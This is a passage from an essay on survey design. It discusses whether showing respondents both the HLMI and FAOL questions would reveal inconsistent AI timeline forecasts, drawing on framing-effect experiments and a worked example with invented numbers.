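| Deaths | 12 of 44 (27%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Gap between versions | 48 points | 8 points |

Most of the wording effect disappeared from the second answers. The fall from 76% to 48% in the version about lives saved would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Some students may have noticed that the two versions matched and made their answers consistent. Others may have repeated their first choice, which would have been easy because the certain option came first on the page in both versions. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases the student would have answered the second question differently without the first.

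The problem about lotteries shows the opposite. In the plain version, students chose between two lotteries, one of which was clearly better. The disguised version offered the same two lotteries but combined some of the outcomes, so that the worse lottery had two ways to win and only one way to lose. Of the 89 students, 85 chose the better lottery in the plain version and 29 chose it in the disguised version. At least 56 students, or 63%, must therefore have chosen differently in the two versions. Seeing the plain version first didn't help. Of the 45 students who did, 12 chose the better lottery in the disguised version, compared with 17 of the 44 who saw the disguised version first.

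The third problem was about which parent should get custody of a child. None of the researchers' analyses showed the inconsistency that the problem's inventor had reported.

#### Guessing the purpose

In a second experiment, Lambdin and Shaffer gave the three problems to 72 other students and asked them what the researcher was trying to find out. They marked leniently, for example accepting any answer to the custody problem that mentioned the effect of rewording. Even so, 32% guessed correctly for the disease problem, 7% for the custody problem and 3% for the lotteries, although 88% could identify the purpose of a deliberately obvious practice study. Of 46 members of a professional society for research on judgment, 54% expected the custody problem to be completely transparent, so experts' intuitions are a poor guide to whether participants will see a problem's purpose.

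These results weaken the claim that people who see both questions work out what is being tested, but guessing a researcher's hypothesis is harder than noticing that two questions overlap. A student could realise that saving 200 out of 600 people means letting 400 die, and change her answer to match, without knowing what the experiment was for. The disease problem had the most correct guesses and a clear order effect, while hardly anyone guessed the hypothesis for the lotteries and few people changed their choice to be consistent. This fits the explanation, but three problems are too few to establish a pattern.

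HLMI and FAOL would probably be more like the disease problem. Both definitions refer to machines that work better and more cheaply than human workers, so anyone who reads them close together is likely to compare them. The connection between the two ways of asking about timing is easier to miss. If Lena says that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years, and is later asked for its chance of arriving within 20 and 40 years, she has to remember her earlier answer and work out whether the new ones fit it.

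#### Reading a difference into the questions

Seeing both questions can also widen the gap between a person's answers. If Lena has just given a date for machines doing every task and is then asked about every occupation, she may assume the second question means something different, perhaps the date when employers actually replace everyone. She would then give a later date than if she had seen only the FAOL question.

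Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar explanation for the Linda problem. People who saw "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might have taken the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This was one reason they asked people to rate each statement's likelihood from 1 to 9, since it is natural to rate overlapping possibilities separately. Even so, 82% rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller".

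A problem about tennis included a more direct check of how people read the predictions. Of 93 people, 72% rated Björn Borg more likely to lose the first set of the Wimbledon final but win the match than to lose the first set. Another 56 people were given made-up set-by-set results and marked which predictions each result would fulfil. Almost all counted a first-set loss as fulfilling the prediction that Borg would lose the first set, whether or not he won the match.

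A survey of AI researchers could use the same method. It could describe a world in which machines can do each task in a head teacher's working day, but no machine can do the whole job as well as a person. Respondents would then say whether HLMI and FAOL have each arrived in that world. If many said HLMI had arrived but FAOL had not, their late dates for FAOL might be coherent.

### Asking people whether their answers should match

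An even simpler check is to show people both questions and ask whether both should get the same answer. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, had 31 psychology students answer nine pairs of problems on a computer, mixed with unrelated ones so that paired problems never appeared back to back. Afterwards the students saw each pair together and said whether the two situations should be treated the same way. Average answers differed between versions for eight of the nine pairs, so people can contradict themselves within a single session.

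Students' views on whether the two versions should be treated differently varied a great deal. In the disease problem, 65% of the students answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said the versions should be treated differently. So at least 55% gave different answers without believing that they should, which Frisch calls a true framing effect. Students answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so some of them may have moved by only a point, possibly through carelessness.

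In another pair, the students imagined getting painful tennis elbow, either after paying $300 to join a club or without having paid anything. Economists usually advise people to ignore money they can't get back. But 77% of the students expected to play more often if they had paid, and at least 73% said the two cases should be treated differently. Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect because the students disagreed with the economists' rule and followed their own view.

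We don't yet know which kind the gap between HLMI and FAOL would be. Suppose Lena gives 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. If she then says that the two dates should be about the same, she is incoherent by her own standards. If she says that FAOL should come much later because a job is more than a list of tasks, her answers reflect a disagreement about the rule. Grace and colleagues suggest possible explanations of both kinds, and also asking respondents how the two dates should compare would help considerably in separating them.

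### Would AI researchers do better than students?

AI researchers know far more about probability than most students, but this may not prevent errors when they see only one question. On the direct-subtle test about Linda, 85% of doctoral students in decision science broke the conjunction rule, almost as many as the 89% of undergraduates. Training made a large difference only when the connection between the two statements was obvious. In the transparent test with ratings from 1 to 9, 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

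General intelligence seems to give no more protection. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases, including the conjunction effect and framing effects, were unrelated to cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* adds that these effects are largely independent of intelligence when each person gets only one version. Knowing a rule helps only if a person has a reason to apply it, and someone who sees a single question has nothing to compare it with.

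Thinking harder about a single version doesn't seem to reduce wording effects much either. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave participants one version of each of several decision problems and asked half the participants to justify their choices. The wording effects were just as common among those who had to give reasons.

Intelligence probably does not make AI researchers immune to wording effects. But a gap between two groups who each saw one question does not show that the researchers would contradict themselves if they saw both, because training seems to matter most when one person sees both questions. These conclusions come from experiments with students, doctors and professional forecasters, so they are only a reasonable guess about AI researchers.

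### Which answer is the real one?

Tversky and Kahneman defend giving each version of a question to a separate group because people rarely face two versions side by side in everyday life. A doctor judges the probability of one diagnosis without being prompted to judge a broader one too. Answers to a single question may therefore give a more realistic picture of everyday reasoning. The argument also applies to AI forecasts. If a journalist asks an AI researcher when machines will be able to do everything, the researcher will probably give one date, and nobody will ask for another about occupations.

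One reply is that asking each person a single question isn't neutral. In *Within-Subjects Designs*, Greenwald (1976) acknowledges that practice and carry-over between conditions can distort the results when one person goes through several, but he points out that receiving only one condition is a context too. Using separate groups can even hide distinctions that people do make. Lambdin and Shaffer cite research in which base rates (how common something is in a population) hardly affected judgments when separate groups got different ones, but had a large effect when the same people saw several.

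Another reply is that realism depends on the purpose. The answer to a single question is the right one to study for predicting what Lena will tell a journalist. But a government planning for automation has time to consider tasks and occupations together, and would want the forecast Lena stands by after considering both.

Researchers disagree about whether people have a settled belief to reveal. The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". On that view, asking Lena both questions helps her find the forecast she already held. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people don't have a consistent set of beliefs hidden beneath careless errors. If they are right, Lena has no true date for FAOL until someone asks, and a joint question leads her to construct one. That date may be more useful than her first reaction, but it would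 not be what she believed before the survey.

### Asking everyone both questions in random order

A survey can compare answers both between and within respondents. Lambdin and Shaffer recommend giving everyone both versions in random order, as they did with their students. The first answers allow an ordinary between-respondent comparison, because people haven't seen the other question yet. The complete pairs allow a within-respondent comparison. Because half the people get each question second, the survey can also measure how much the first question changes the answer to the next.

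Suppose AI Impacts gave 2,000 researchers both questions and asked for the chance of each milestone within 40 years. All the numbers below are invented:

| Order | Average for HLMI | Average for FAOL | HLMI minus FAOL | People who gave FAOL the lower chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, HLMI first | 55% | 47% | 8 points | 250 |
| 1,000 people, FAOL first | 31% | 25% | 6 points | 200 |

The first answers are 55% for HLMI and 25% for FAOL, a gap of 30 points. A survey that put each question to a separate group would have found the same gap. But each person's two answers differ by only 7 points on average.

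The order of the questions accounts for the rest. HLMI gets 55% when it comes first and 31% when it comes second, a difference of 24 points. FAOL gets 25% when it comes first and 47% when it comes second, a difference of 22. If H₁ and H₂ are the average answers for HLMI in first and second place, and F₁ and F₂ are those for FAOL, the amount of interference is:

½ × [(H₁ − H₂) + (F₂ − F₁)] = ½ × (24 + 22) = 23 points

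The gap between answers to the two questions is 30 points in first answers and 7 points within individuals, a difference of 23 points. If question order made no difference, the two gaps would be equal, and analysts could treat each person's pair of answers as the answers that person would have given to each question alone.

The last column shows that 450 of the 2,000 people, or 22.5%, gave FAOL a lower chance than HLMI. If HLMI implies FAOL, these people contradicted themselves with both questions in front of them. The 30-point gap in first answers means that at least 30% of people would give conflicting answers if they saw each question alone. Seeing both questions therefore made at least 7.5% of people consistent, and the real figure could be much higher. Neither 22.5% nor 30% is the overall rate of incoherence, because the two figures apply to different ways of asking the questions.

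#### Anchoring or repair?

Strong interference, as in this example, could have two causes, both of which bring the two answers closer together. People may anchor on their first answer, starting from it and not moving far enough away. Or they may notice the coherence rule and change their second answer to obey it.

A control question could help to distinguish anchoring from an effort to be consistent. Some people would estimate the chance of HLMI within 40 years and then the chance of something unrelated, such as a person walking on Mars by then. Consistency doesn't require those answers to be related, so if a high number for HLMI still led to a high number for Mars, anchoring would be the likely cause. The survey could also let people revise their first answer, if the software saved the original. Someone who goes back to lower her estimate for HLMI has probably noticed a conflict between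 her answers.

Putting more distance between the questions should reduce interference. Lambdin and Shaffer describe a continuum from both versions on one page, to separate pages, to different days, weeks or months. In their own experiments, separate pages made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to detect differences much below 20 percentage points. Leaving several weeks between the questions would make it harder for people to remember their first answer, but it would also let news and ordinary instability affect the second.

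#### What this would take in ESPAI

In the 2023 survey, asking each person about both milestones in random order would have required only three more numbers per person. But the questions about surgeons and other occupations would have had to come after both milestones, or they would have affected one order more than the other. Both milestones would also have needed the same assumption about disruption to science and the same years, instead of 40 for one and 50 for the other.

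The 2,488 people who gave a usable answer to either question would have been plenty to test for an order effect. Half of them got each timing wording, which leaves about 622 people for each order within a wording. If answers have a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error for an order effect on either milestone would be about 4 points. The team could test the two timing wordings in the same way, by asking some people both versions.
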